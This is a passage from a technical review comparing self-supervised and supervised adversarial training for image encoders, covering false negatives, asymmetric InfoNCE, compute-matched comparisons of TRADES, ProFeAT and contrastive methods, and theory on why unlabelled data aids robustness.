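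The contrastive attack does less damage to the classifier partly because it ignores the classifier, but that is only part of the explanation. The same attack cut accuracy from 84.27% to 19.58% on an encoder without adversarial training, at only half the budget. Adversarial training therefore protected the encoder against the contrastive attack, but much of that protection did not carry over to classification.

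If the mismatch matters, making the training task more like classification should help. The final phase of DynACL++ does this by training on cluster labels with TRADES. Adding this phase to ACL, without changing the augmentation during pretraining, raised robust accuracy by 5.6 points. The new loss and the 25 extra epochs may account for some of that gain. Fan and colleagues saw a smaller benefit from cluster labels in AdvCL, about 1.2 points under PGD.

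Addepalli and colleagues tested the same idea by changing the teacher in DeACL-style distillation. The table gives their results for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100, with robust accuracy measured under the GAMA attack. The student's loss never uses labels directly, and they evaluated the student with a linear probe in every row except the third.

| Teacher and set-up | Teacher clean / robust | Student clean / robust |
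|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ordinary training | 70.85 / 0 | 50.71 / 24.63 |
| TRADES, supervised | 59.88 / 25.89 | 54.86 / 27.17 |
| SimCLR, student matches the outputs of a classifier trained on the teacher | 70.85 / 0 | 54.48 / 23.20 |
| SimCLR, with a new trainable projector | 70.85 / 0 | 57.51 / 24.10 |

With the TRADES teacher, the student gained 2.5 points in robust accuracy and 4.2 in clean accuracy, even though this teacher was 11 points worse than the SimCLR teacher on clean images. The student was also slightly more robust than its teacher.

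Unlike the SimCLR teacher, the TRADES teacher was trained with labels and is robust, and either difference could have helped the student. A supervised teacher with no adversarial training would separate the two effects, but Addepalli and colleagues report that comparison only for students that were not adversarially trained either. Labels clearly mattered for those students. A student of the SimCLR teacher reached 64.90% clean accuracy, while a student of a supervised teacher reached 71.73%, even though the supervised teacher was deliberately undertrained and slightly less accurate than the SimCLR one.

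The last two rows of the table also reduce the mismatch, but neither makes the student more robust. In the third row, the student learns to reproduce class scores instead of SimCLR features, which raises clean accuracy by 3.8 points and lowers robust accuracy by 1.4 points. The fourth row shows the test of a new projector described above. The projector let the student's features differ more from the teacher's, and their average cosine similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.18, but only clean accuracy improved.

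The same thing happens in the full ProFeAT method. Removing its projector lowered clean accuracy from 61.05% to 55.35% and raised robust accuracy slightly, from 27.41% to 27.86%. A poor match between teacher and task therefore seems to reduce mainly the student's clean accuracy. Based on the table, I think the TRADES teacher improved robustness mainly because it was robust itself, but only the missing experiment could confirm that.

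### Negatives from the same class

Without labels, a contrastive loss pushes each image away from all the others in the batch, including those from its own class, which are called false negatives. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, each image has about 51 of these. Huynh and Kornblith (2020), in *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation*, argue that false negatives slow training and make the network discard information about what images have in common. Their argument concerns ordinary training and clean accuracy.

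*Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to robustness. If training pushes every image away from every other image, the images end up spread evenly through the feature space. Classes then form loose clusters, and many images lie so close to a class boundary that a small perturbation can move them across it.

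To check this, they compared SimCLR with supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to treat images of the same class as positives. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class for the supervised network, but only 1.19 times for SimCLR. The supervised network was also more robust, but this is a correlation. A narrow margin makes a network vulnerable only if a perturbation can move the features far enough to cross it, which these distances do not measure.

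Gupta and colleagues also tried a method that stops treating two images in a batch as negatives when the similarity of their features exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.7 as the features become more reliable.

The new method is reported to close up to 68% of the robustness gap between self-supervised and supervised contrastive learning. This figure comes from networks trained without adversarial training and tested with a weak, single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). At 16/255, the supervised network lost 67% of its clean accuracy, SimCLR lost 86%, and SimCLR with the new method lost 73%. The method therefore removed 13 of the 19 points of difference, or 68%. Under PGD or AutoAttack at 8/255, the ordinary supervised and SimCLR networks both score 0%, so the 68% has little bearing on the comparisons in the earlier sections.

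The same paper has more relevant results for adversarially trained networks, where the gains are much smaller. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, removing likely false negatives raised RoCL from 40.8% to 43.1% and ACL from 39.8% to 41.3%. The comparison includes no adversarially trained supervised network, so it doesn't show how much of the gap removing them closes. The RoCL baseline is also surprisingly strong, almost 15 points above Luo and colleagues' measurement. For ACL the two papers differ by only about 2 points, so a larger network probably doesn't fully explain the RoCL difference.

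CIFAR-100 has more classes than CIFAR-10, so each image has fewer false negatives, only about 5 in a batch of 512. If false negatives were the main problem, label-free training should compare better with supervised training on CIFAR-100. But in the results of Luo and colleagues, ACL reaches 81% of the supervised network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and only 67% on CIFAR-100. This doesn't rule out false negatives, because each one may do more damage on CIFAR-100. *Incremental False Negative Detection for Contrastive Learning* (2021) found that, in ordinary training, false negatives did more harm on datasets with more classes even though they were rarer.

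Supervised contrastive learning gives the strongest evidence that the choice of pairs matters under adversarial training. Ghofrani and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 encoders adversarially on CIFAR-100 and attacked them with 40-step PGD at 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 7.83% for the contrastive encoder trained without labels, 14.80% for the ordinary supervised network and 17.11% for the supervised contrastive network. So a contrastive loss can produce a robust encoder if labels determine which images it treats as similar.

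However, those labels both remove the false negatives and train the network to pull images of the same class together, which Gupta and colleagues' method does not do. The difference may also be unusually large, because contrastive learning probably suffers more from a short run than supervised training does. Ghofrani and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, while ACL and DynACL train for 1,000. Without adversarial training, Ghofrani and colleagues' SimCLR network reached 84.27% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.7% for the one Gupta and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs.

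Methods without negatives avoid this problem. Gupta and colleagues compared published ImageNet networks with ordinary training under AutoAttack at a tiny budget of 0.25/255. A ResNet-50 trained with BYOL, which uses no negatives, scored 17.34%, slightly more than a supervised one at 16.16% and far more than SimCLR, which uses negatives, at 4.41%. These networks also differ in other ways, but the result fits the earlier finding that adding negatives to DeACL's second stage made DeACL worse.

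### Perturbed images as positives

Perturbed images can also cause problems when used as positives. In the earlier InfoNCE example, the attack made the perturbed view more similar to a different image than to its clean partner. The loss then pulls the two views together, which moves the perturbed view back towards its clean partner but also moves the clean view towards the wrong image. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (Yu, Lou and colleagues, 2022) calls this identity confusion.

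Their first remedy is to make the pull unequal. For a clean vector z and a perturbed vector z′, they replace the ordinary similarity with

s_α(z, z′) = α · s(z → z′) + (1 − α) · s(z′ → z)

The arrow means that training moves only the first vector and holds the second still. With α = 0.5, the clean and perturbed vectors move equally, as in ordinary InfoNCE. With a smaller α, the perturbed vector moves more than the clean one. In the full method, α rises towards 0.5 as the distance between clean and perturbed features shrinks, because the perturbed images are then less likely to resemble the wrong image.

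The second remedy gives more weight to negative pairs (pairs of different images) whose features are too similar, which should push a perturbed image away from the image it has come to resemble. It also corrects statistically for the share of negative pairs whose images probably belong to the same class.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a standard linear probe, the two remedies together raised RoCL's robust accuracy from 38.98% to 42.96% and AdvCL's from 51.00% to 52.65%. These accuracies were measured under 20-step PGD, which, as shown above, greatly overestimates the robustness of both methods. The gains of two to four points could therefore partly reflect a change in how well PGD attacks the network.

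Yu and colleagues also tested the parts separately in a simplified contrastive method. A fixed α below 0.5, the most direct remedy for identity confusion, raised clean accuracy from 78.90% to 81.29% but left robust accuracy at about 50.2%. Changing α on a schedule during training added 1.1 points of robust accuracy.

The second remedy seems to matter more. In AdvCL, removing the extra weight on similar pairs lowered robust accuracy from 52.96% to 50.01%. Removing only the correction for same-class images lowered it to 51.61%, which is some further evidence that false negatives reduce robustness.

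The extreme setting α = 1 supports the idea of identity confusion. In this setting, only the clean vectors move towards the perturbed ones, and all images collapsed to a single point. Yu and colleagues conclude that perturbed images pull clean ones towards other images. That is plausible, but setting α = 1 also stops the positive pairs from correcting the perturbed vectors, which could itself make training unstable.

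### Do the two kinds of training learn different features?

All of these explanations suggest that a network trained without labels learns different, less useful features. However, Ghofrani and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the features of supervised and contrastive networks more alike. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar a network's features are for each pair of images and then compares that pattern between two networks or two layers. The networks' later layers had little in common after ordinary training but were much more similar after adversarial training. They describe the networks as converging on a universal set of features.

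Labels still matter, however. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive encoder in the same study scored 11.91% under PGD at 8/255, while the supervised network scored 32.52%. Two networks can evidently be similar by CKA and still differ by 20 points in robust accuracy. CKA describes the overall arrangement of many images, while robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation of each one, so a small difference in features could have a large effect on robustness.

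Ghofrani and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation. They compared each layer's features for clean images with its features for perturbed ones, and found that the similarity dropped in the middle layers of the adversarially trained contrastive network. Adversarial full fine-tuning reduced the drop and made the network more robust. But fine-tuning with labels changes the whole network, so the drop could be a symptom of low robustness instead of a cause. They also found that training with larger perturbations made clean and perturbed features more similar, especially near the output. Changing the training attack affects more than similarity, so this experiment doesn't show that the drop is a cause either.

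A better test would reward similar features directly and change nothing else in the training. DynACL-AIR comes close because it adds such a reward to DynACL, but it is only 0.13 points more robust than DynACL in the CIFAR-10 figures that Fang and colleagues list.

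## Which method wins when training costs are equal?

With a small compute budget, supervised adversarial training wins. With about as much compute as TRADES usually uses, ProFeAT is either slightly ahead or clearly behind, depending on how one counts the compute for its teacher. ProFeAT leads clearly only when it gets more compute than TRADES. This evidence comes from one dataset and one network, because published comparisons rarely give both kinds of training the same compute budget.

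### Counting training passes

Addepalli and colleagues compare training compute by counting passes per training image over a whole training run. A pass is roughly a forward run through the network plus the backward run that computes the gradient. Each attack step takes one pass, and the weight update takes another. TRADES uses 10 attack steps, so an epoch takes 11 passes and 110 epochs take 1,210.

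The table gives their counts, plus estimates for BYORL and 3SAT that follow the same rule.

| Method | Epochs | Passes per epoch | Passes for a second network | Total | Multiple of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 110 | 10 + 1 = 11 | – | 1,210 | 1.0 |
| DeACL | 100 | 7 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 1.4 |
| ProFeAT | 100 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1.5 |
| AP-DPE | 450 | 10 + 1 = 11 | – | 4,950 | 4.1 |
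| RoCL | 1,000 | 5 + 1 = 6 | – | 6,000 | 5.0 |
| 3SAT (estimate) | 1,000 | 5 + 1 = 6 | – | 6,000 | 5.0 |
| ACL, DynACL | 1,000 | 2 × (5 + 1) = 12 | – | 12,000 | 9.9 |
| DynACL++ | 1,025 | 12 | – | 12,300 | 10.2 |
| AdvCL | 1,000 | 12 | 1,000 | 13,000 | 10.7 |
| BYORL (estimate) | 1,000 | 2 × (40 + 1) = 82 | – | 82,000 | 68 |

ACL takes twice as much compute as RoCL because it perturbs two views of each image instead of one. DeACL and ProFeAT take much less because only their student trains on adversarial examples, and only for 100 epochs. Most of their compute goes to the teacher's 1,000 epochs of training on clean images.

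Most label-free methods used several times as much compute as TRADES and were still less robust. On CIFAR-10, ACL used about ten times as many passes as TRADES and scored 8 points lower.

BYORL needs by far the most computation of any method in the table, but much of that computation adds little robust accuracy. When Gowal and colleagues trained it with different numbers of Auto-PGD steps, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 was 40.59% with 10 steps, 43.27% with 20, and 43.64% with either 40 or 60. Using 20 steps instead of 40 would lower robust accuracy by less than half a point and cut the estimate to 42,000 passes, which is still 35 times as many as TRADES needs.

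The counts are rough, and ProFeAT's is much too low because the published figure counts each epoch of teacher training as one pass. SimCLR processes two views of every image, so each of those epochs should count as two passes, which would raise ProFeAT's total from 1,800 to 2,800. The same approach would add a pass per epoch to TRADES, which processes both a clean and a perturbed image when it updates the weights, but this would raise its total only to 1,320.

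The difference in training compute between DeACL and ProFeAT in the table is probably not real. Addepalli and colleagues report one more pass per epoch for ProFeAT, but they also report that both methods take 4 minutes 50 seconds per epoch on WideResNet-34-10. ProFeAT's projector adds only 0.009% to the number of arithmetic operations.

### Training times in hours

Fang and colleagues report the following pretraining times on a single RTX 3090 graphics card.

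| Method | Hours |
|---|---|
| 3SAT | 14.28 |
| DynACL | 29.4 |
| ACL | 32.7 |
| AdvCL | 105.0 |

3SAT has half as many passes as DynACL and took 49% as long, so their times agree well with the pass counts. AdvCL, however, took more than three times as long as ACL with only 8% more passes. The pass counts exclude AdvCL's additional views and its losses on cluster labels, but it is unclear whether these explain the whole difference. Fang and colleagues also describe the hardware as "similarly configured", so they may not have timed every method on the same machine.

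The 3SAT paper explains the method's speed with a formula that counts forward and backward passes separately. With K attack steps, 3SAT needs 4 + 2K passes per training step, while DynACL needs 4 + 4K because it computes two perturbations. At K = 5, 3SAT needs 14 passes and DynACL needs 24, a saving of 42%. The saving approaches half only as K grows, so something other than the number of passes must also have helped 3SAT.

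Fang and colleagues don't report a training time for their supervised baseline, which also trained on 10 million synthetic images, so either method could have used more compute. A fair test of 3SAT's 66.79% would train a supervised network for the same number of hours on the same images.

Training times from different papers are hard to compare because the hardware differs. BYORL took about 19 hours to train a double-width ResNet-34 on 32 Google TPU v3 cores, or about 600 core-hours. The quadruple-width network took 3 days. ProFeAT's student, a WideResNet-34-10, took about 8 hours to train on CIFAR-100 with one A100. At the same speed per pass, its teacher would take another 10 hours by the published count of passes, or 20 hours if passes on both views are counted.

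Counts of passes or hours leave out the trial runs that researchers use to choose settings. For instance, Addepalli and colleagues tuned their SimCLR teacher, which raised the student's clean accuracy from 62.20% to 63.07% and its robust accuracy under GAMA from 26.13% to 26.57% in a variant of ProFeAT with a trainable projector. They don't say how many runs the tuning took.

These figures also exclude labelling costs, so they show which method does better with the same compute but not which is cheaper overall. A label-free method that needs more compute than TRADES could still cost less if labels are expensive, as they are for medical images that only a specialist can classify.

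### A comparison at similar cost

Addepalli and colleagues ran two experiments that allow a comparison of ProFeAT and TRADES at roughly equal training compute, although that wasn't their aim. In one, they trained ProFeAT's teacher for fewer epochs. In the other, they trained both methods with fewer attack steps.

The table combines the results for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100. The label-free encoders use a standard linear probe. Addepalli and colleagues don't give total passes for these runs, so the first column of passes applies their counting rule. The second counts every view used in a weight update, including both SimCLR views. The totals for TRADES with 2 and 5 steps assume the usual 110 epochs.

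| Training | Passes, published rule | Passes, all views | Clean | Robust (GAMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2 attack steps | 330 | 440 | 60.80 | 24.49 |
| TRADES, 5 attack steps | 660 | 770 | 61.05 | 25.87 |
| TRADES, 10 attack steps | 1,210 | 1,320 | 59.88 | 25.89 |
| ProFeAT, 100-epoch teacher | 900 | 1,000 | 49.37 | 20.86 |
| ProFeAT, 200-epoch teacher | 1,000 | 1,200 | 56.16 | 24.15 |
| ProFeAT, 500-epoch teacher | 1,300 | 1,800 | 59.62 | 26.75 |
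| ProFeAT, 1,000-epoch teacher, 2 attack steps | 1,500 | 2,500 | 60.43 | 26.90 |
| ProFeAT, 1,000-epoch teacher | 1,800 | 2,800 | 61.05 | 27.41 |

TRADES wins at small training budgets. With 5 attack steps and 660 passes, it beats the 1,000-pass version of ProFeAT by 4.9 points in clean accuracy and 1.7 in robust accuracy. Even with 2 steps and 330 passes, TRADES is slightly more robust than that version of ProFeAT. ProFeAT's budget can't be cut much further, because its student alone takes 800 passes and a short teacher run produces poor features. The teacher reached only 55.73% clean accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 70.85% after 1,000.

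When ProFeAT and 10-step TRADES use about the same number of training passes, which one does better depends on whether both SimCLR views are counted. The published rule doesn't count both, which makes ProFeAT with a 500-epoch teacher the closest match. It uses 7% more passes than TRADES, has nearly the same clean accuracy, and is 0.9 points more robust. If both views count, the closest match is ProFeAT with a 200-epoch teacher, and TRADES leads by 3.7 points on clean images and 1.7 under attack. Counting both seems fairer, since both go through the network.

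A lead of 0.9 points would be weak evidence in any case. Using another TRADES network from the same paper as the baseline, one that scored 60.22% on clean images and 26.36% under GAMA, would cut the lead to 0.4 points. AutoAugment also accounts for about 2 points of ProFeAT's robust accuracy.

With its full budget, ProFeAT leads 10-step TRADES by 1.5 points in robust accuracy, but it uses 1.5 to 2.1 times as many passes. Cutting ProFeAT's attack from 5 steps to 2 removes 300 passes and lowers accuracy by only 0.5 points. DeACL is even less sensitive to the number of attack steps, scoring 24.66% with 5 and 24.89% with 2.

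Addepalli and colleagues didn't combine a shorter teacher run with a weaker attack. A 500-epoch teacher with 2 attack steps would take 1,000 passes by their rule, or 1,500 counting both views. If the drops in accuracy from the two changes added up, this version would reach about 26.2% accuracy under GAMA and 59% on clean images. That would be about level with TRADES at 1,210 passes, but no better than TRADES at 660.

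### Can supervised training use a larger budget?

Training TRADES for as many passes as ProFeAT probably wouldn't make it more robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks overfit badly. After a certain point, further training makes a network more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. This effect, called robust overfitting, surprised researchers because ordinary deep networks can usually train for a very long time without losing much accuracy on new images.

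Rice and colleagues found the effect on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN (photographed house numbers), under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that was most robust on held-out images during training. Early stopping alone matched the gains of almost all the more complicated methods proposed since Madry-style training. Rice and colleagues also tried regularization and data augmentation, but no single remedy did much better than early stopping.

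TRADES therefore probably gets most of its benefit within its first 110 epochs. The table above also suggests that stronger training attacks don't help much, since going from 5 attack steps to 10 nearly doubled the compute and left robust accuracy unchanged.

With ProFeAT, additional compute can go toward training the teacher for longer. The teacher trains without attacks, so robust overfitting doesn't affect this stage. Extending the teacher's training from 200 to 500 epochs raised the student's robust accuracy by 2.6 points, and extending it to 1,000 epochs added another 0.7. Addepalli and colleagues kept the student's training at 100 epochs, so it's unclear whether longer training would make the student overfit.

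However, supervised training can use more compute in other ways. DAJAT trains on a second version of each image, which should roughly double the compute per epoch and bring 110 epochs to about 2,400 passes. On CIFAR-100, the gain from that second version was about as large as ProFeAT's lead over TRADES, so a supervised method with ProFeAT's compute budget could probably match ProFeAT.

Adding synthetic images lets supervised training use much larger budgets still, but no experiment described here compares the two kinds of training at that scale with equal compute.

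### Sharing one encoder across tasks

Label-free pretraining becomes cheaper per task if several tasks share the same encoder. Addepalli and colleagues adapted their encoders to new datasets with 25 epochs of TRADES. At 10 attack steps, this would take 275 passes, compared with 1,210 for training a new network with TRADES. If n tasks share an encoder that took P passes to pretrain, sharing is cheaper when

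P + 275n < 1,210n

For ProFeAT, P is 1,800, and sharing takes less compute once there are at least two tasks, or three if all views are counted. The threshold is 13 tasks for ACL and 88 for BYORL. These figures assume datasets of similar size, because the counts are per training image.

But tasks can also share a supervised encoder, which takes less compute to train than any label-free encoder in the first table. Sharing is therefore a reason to choose label-free training only if label-free encoders work better on new tasks, or if the pretraining images are unlabelled.

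The next table shows how well the WideResNet-34-10 encoders transferred after 25 epochs of adversarial full fine-tuning. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under GAMA. Caltech-101 has only 2,416 training images, covering 101 kinds of object plus a background class.

| Pretraining data → new task | TRADES | DeACL | ProFeAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 64.58 / 32.78 | 61.65 / 28.34 | 74.12 / 36.04 |
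| CIFAR-100 → STL-10 | 64.22 / 31.01 | 60.89 / 30.00 | 68.77 / 31.23 |
| CIFAR-10 → Caltech-101 | 62.46 / 39.40 | 62.65 / 39.18 | 66.11 / 42.12 |
| CIFAR-100 → Caltech-101 | 64.97 / 41.02 | 61.01 / 39.09 | 64.16 / 41.25 |

ProFeAT is about 3 points more robust than TRADES when both transfer from CIFAR-10, but only 0.2 points more robust when they transfer from CIFAR-100. This may be because a network trained with only ten labels discards information that isn't needed to separate those classes, while a network trained with 100 labels has to keep more of it. DeACL is less robust than TRADES in all four cases, so an encoder trained without labels doesn't necessarily transfer better.

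Sharing an encoder across tasks can also give lower accuracy than training on the new task directly. Gowal and colleagues trained BYORL on CIFAR-10 and then fitted an adversarial linear probe on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 was 14.82%, about twice the 7.21% of a supervised encoder transferred in the same way, but they note that networks trained directly on CIFAR-100 are much more robust. Someone with many small tasks might still accept the lower accuracy, because a linear probe takes very little compute to train.

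### Shortening label-free training

Label-free training could also become competitive by needing fewer passes. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* presents CF-AMC-SSL, which combines two ways of reducing the number of passes.

The first, from EMP-SSL, is to take 16 crops of every image instead of 2. Training pulls the features of each crop towards the average for that image, while a second term keeps the features varied so that they don't collapse. Each epoch takes more compute, but the network learns much more from it and so needs far fewer epochs.

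The second is free adversarial training, introduced in 2019. PGD training normally computes several gradients to build the perturbation, then another to update the weights. Free training computes the gradients for the perturbation and the weights in one backward pass and updates both together, so the attack needs no extra passes. It repeats this m times on each batch before moving to the next.

The study timed these methods on one A6000 graphics card. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 at ℓ∞ 8/255, with an adversarial linear probe on the encoders trained without labels.

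| Training | Minutes | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, 5-step PGD, 500 epochs | 934 | 72.86 | 16.81 | 12.57 |
| EMP-SSL, 5-step PGD, 30 epochs | 530 | 76.55 | 28.49 | 26.57 |
| SimCLR, free, m = 3, 167 epochs | 157 | 70.25 | 24.50 | 22.31 |
| CF-AMC-SSL, m = 3, 10 epochs | 97 | 75.78 | 33.34 | 27.74 |
| CF-AMC-SSL, m = 5, 6 epochs | 97 | 71.89 | 34.94 | 30.14 |
| CF-AMC-SSL, m = 5, 18 epochs | 291 | 76.28 | 37.50 | – |
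| Supervised, free, m = 3, 300 epochs | 155 | 82.63 | 16.27 | – |
| Supervised, free, m = 7, 300 epochs | 360 | 74.63 | 23.75 | – |

CF-AMC-SSL took about a tenth as long to train as adversarial SimCLR, an earlier label-free method, and was more robust. It needs about 480 passes per image (16 crops × 3 repeats × 10 epochs), well under half as many as TRADES.

Some of the AutoAttack figures look unreliable. EMP-SSL's reported accuracy rises from 23.93% at 4/255 to 26.57% at 8/255, but a larger budget shouldn't raise accuracy because it allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. On CIFAR-100, EMP-SSL's AutoAttack and PGD figures are identical at all three budgets, which suggests a copying error.

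CF-AMC-SSL beats supervised networks that are less than half as robust under PGD as the TRADES encoder of Addepalli and colleagues. Robust overfitting may partly explain their low robustness, since training for 300 epochs with 3 or 7 repeats updates the weights 900 or 2,100 times per image.

A stronger supervised baseline, such as TRADES, would probably beat CF-AMC-SSL even with the same training time. The first supervised network in the table took 155 minutes for about 900 passes. At that speed, TRADES would take about 3.5 hours with 10 attack steps, or just under an hour with 2. On CIFAR-100, CF-AMC-SSL's best AutoAttack accuracy after 97 minutes of training is 16.30%, compared with 23.14% for 10-step TRADES on ResNet-18. On WideResNet-34-10, cutting TRADES to 2 steps lowered its AutoAttack accuracy by less than 2 points. If the drop is similar on ResNet-18, 2-step TRADES would score about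 5 points higher than CF-AMC-SSL and finish sooner.

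## Which method does better when few images are labelled?

With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, label-free pretraining gives up to twice the robust accuracy of supervised adversarial training on pseudo-labels. With 5,000 labels the lead is smaller, and in one comparison it is less than a percentage point. But the pseudo-labels in these experiments came from weak classifiers trained only on the few labelled images. Better pseudo-labels would probably remove most of the lead, at least under the ℓ∞ budget.

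### Why robustness needs more examples

An adversarially trained network can withstand attacks on nearly all of its training images and still fail on most new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found this on CIFAR-10, where a network's robust accuracy was 47% on test images and about 50 points higher on training images. They studied the Gaussian model, a problem simple enough to analyse exactly, to find out whether too little data could be the cause.

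The model has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. An example x of class y is a list of d numbers:

x = y · μ + σ · g

Here μ is a fixed list of numbers that the learner doesn't know, g is noise from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The squares of the entries of μ add up to d, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. The noise may be as strong as a constant times the fourth root of d, which makes it hard to tell the class from any single number.

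A simple way to learn μ is to average the products yᵢxᵢ over the n training examples. Call this average w. The classifier multiplies each entry of a new x by the matching entry of w, adds up the products, and chooses +1 if the total is positive. Schmidt and colleagues proved three results, in which c₁ and c₂ are constants:

- One labelled example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy, with high probability.
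- About c₁ · ε²√d labelled examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy when an attacker can change every number by up to ε, for ε up to ¼.
- With fewer than c₂ · ε²√d / log d labelled examples, no learning method can average much more than 50% robust accuracy. A classifier that gives every input the same class does as well.

For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of d, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

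The gap arises because the attack combines many small changes. The attacker moves each number by ε in the direction that lowers the classifier's total, so the total falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values in w. Noise in w increases that sum without making w better at predicting the class. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n. When the noise is strong, the signal is larger than the attack's effect once n exceeds about 0.64 · ε²σ². Since σ² can grow in proportion to √d, this threshold can grow in proportion to ε²√d, as in the theorem.

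In a made-up example, d is 10,000, every entry of μ is 1 or −1, σ is 6 and ε is 0.25. The typical accuracies are as follows.

| Labelled examples | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 28% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

One example gives an almost perfect ordinary classifier that is worse than guessing under attack.

How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a data model in which every number is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number back to +1 or −1 needs no more than it does for ordinary accuracy. They suggest this is one reason robustness is easier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Rounding does not help in the same way with CIFAR-10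 photographs.

### Why the extra examples need no labels

Two groups independently showed in 2019 that the additional examples in the Gaussian model can be unlabelled. Both used the same procedure:

1. Compute w from the labelled examples.
2. Use w to assign a class to each unlabelled example.
3. Compute a new average from the unlabelled examples, treating the assigned classes as correct.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that one labelled example and a constant times ε²√d unlabelled examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues needed the same number of labelled examples, up to a constant factor.

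Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved a more general version. They set the noise so that n₀ labelled examples give an ordinary error of at most one third. To reach 99.9% robust accuracy, it is then enough to have

- 4 · n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀) labelled examples, or
- n₀ labelled examples and 288 · n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled ones.

The second bound requires 72 times as many images in the larger set, but both bounds grow at the same rate. Both are guarantees, so in practice far fewer extra images may be needed to make up for missing labels.

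The assigned classes don't need to be very accurate. The proof by Carmon and colleagues works if about 58% of them are correct, compared with 50% from guessing. A wrong class cancels part of the signal from a correct one, but the remaining signal points towards μ, and the noise averages out as the number of examples grows. Irrelevant examples, which belong to neither class, do more harm. If they make up half of the unlabelled data, the procedure needs about four times as many unlabelled examples in total.

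These theorems support training on unlabelled images in general, but they don't favour self-supervised adversarial training, because both proofs use pseudo-labelling. They also assume that the few labelled examples are enough to train a useful ordinary classifier. Carmon and colleagues make the same assumption about images, writing that their labelled data already give accurate classifiers that merely lack robustness. This is true of CIFAR-10 with 50,000 labels but not with 500.

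### Adversarial training on pseudo-labels

The method for images follows the same steps, except that the last one is adversarial. An ordinary classifier, the labeller, learns from the labelled images and predicts a class for each unlabelled image. A new network then trains adversarially on all the images.

Uesato and colleagues call their version UAT-FT, for unsupervised adversarial training with fixed targets, and use the Madry-style loss in the last step. Their UAT++ variant adds the stability term from TRADES. Carmon and colleagues call theirs robust self-training and use TRADES with β = 6.

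Adversarial training with a few thousand labelled images and many unlabelled ones works almost as well as training with every image labelled. Uesato and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-8 on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images and tested it with a 20-step gradient attack at ℓ∞ 8/255. Their method, UAT++, reached 54.1% robust accuracy. Training with true labels for all 36,000 images gave 55.5%, and training on the 4,000 labelled images alone gave 32.5%.

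Uesato and colleagues report that UAT++ captured over 97.6% of the improvement that true labels would have brought. That figure appears to be the ratio of the two accuracies, 54.1 to 55.5, whereas the share of the improvement is (54.1 − 32.5) / (55.5 − 32.5), or 94%. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, the same correction lowers the share from 97.9% to 91%. UAT++ still captures most of the improvement on both datasets, but the experiment set aside 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for validation, more than twice the label budget.

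Carmon and colleagues found an even smaller loss in robust accuracy from pseudo-labels on SVHN, with a more accurate labeller. They trained on 73,000 labelled images and 531,000 additional ones, of which the labeller mislabelled only 1.6%. Under a PGD attack at ℓ∞ 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the additional images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels for them and 86.4% with their true labels.

They also varied the number of labels on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-28-10 and 500,000 additional unlabelled images. With 8,000 labels, the network was about as robust as the TRADES network trained on all 50,000, which scored 55.4% under the same PGD attack. With 2,000 labels, it scored 2 points below the TRADES network and about 9 points below the 62.5% that their method reached with all 50,000 labels.

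Uesato and colleagues tested how labeller error affects the method by training labellers on between 500 and 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%. Robust accuracy barely changed for error rates between 7% and 23%. At 48%, it was still 6.3 points higher than with the best method that used no unlabelled images. In ordinary training, by contrast, each additional point of labeller error reduced accuracy by about 0.8 points.

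Their explanation is that the unlabelled images mainly teach the network to keep its predictions stable, which doesn't require the right class. This is consistent with TRADES, whose stability term uses no labels. But their test was easier than training with only 500 labelled images, because the final network always trained on 4,000 correctly labelled images and 16,000 pseudo-labelled ones. Even with the worst labeller, only about 38% of all the training labels were wrong. With only 500 labelled images, nearly all of the labels would come from the labeller.

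### BYORL against UAT-FT on CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues compared BYORL and UAT-FT using the same images and architecture, and varied the share of CIFAR-10 labels from 1% to 100%. BYORL used the labels only to fit a linear classifier on its frozen encoder. At 1%, the 500 labelled images were a random sample, so some classes had more than others. The researchers tested robustness with a combination of strong attacks, including parts of AutoAttack.

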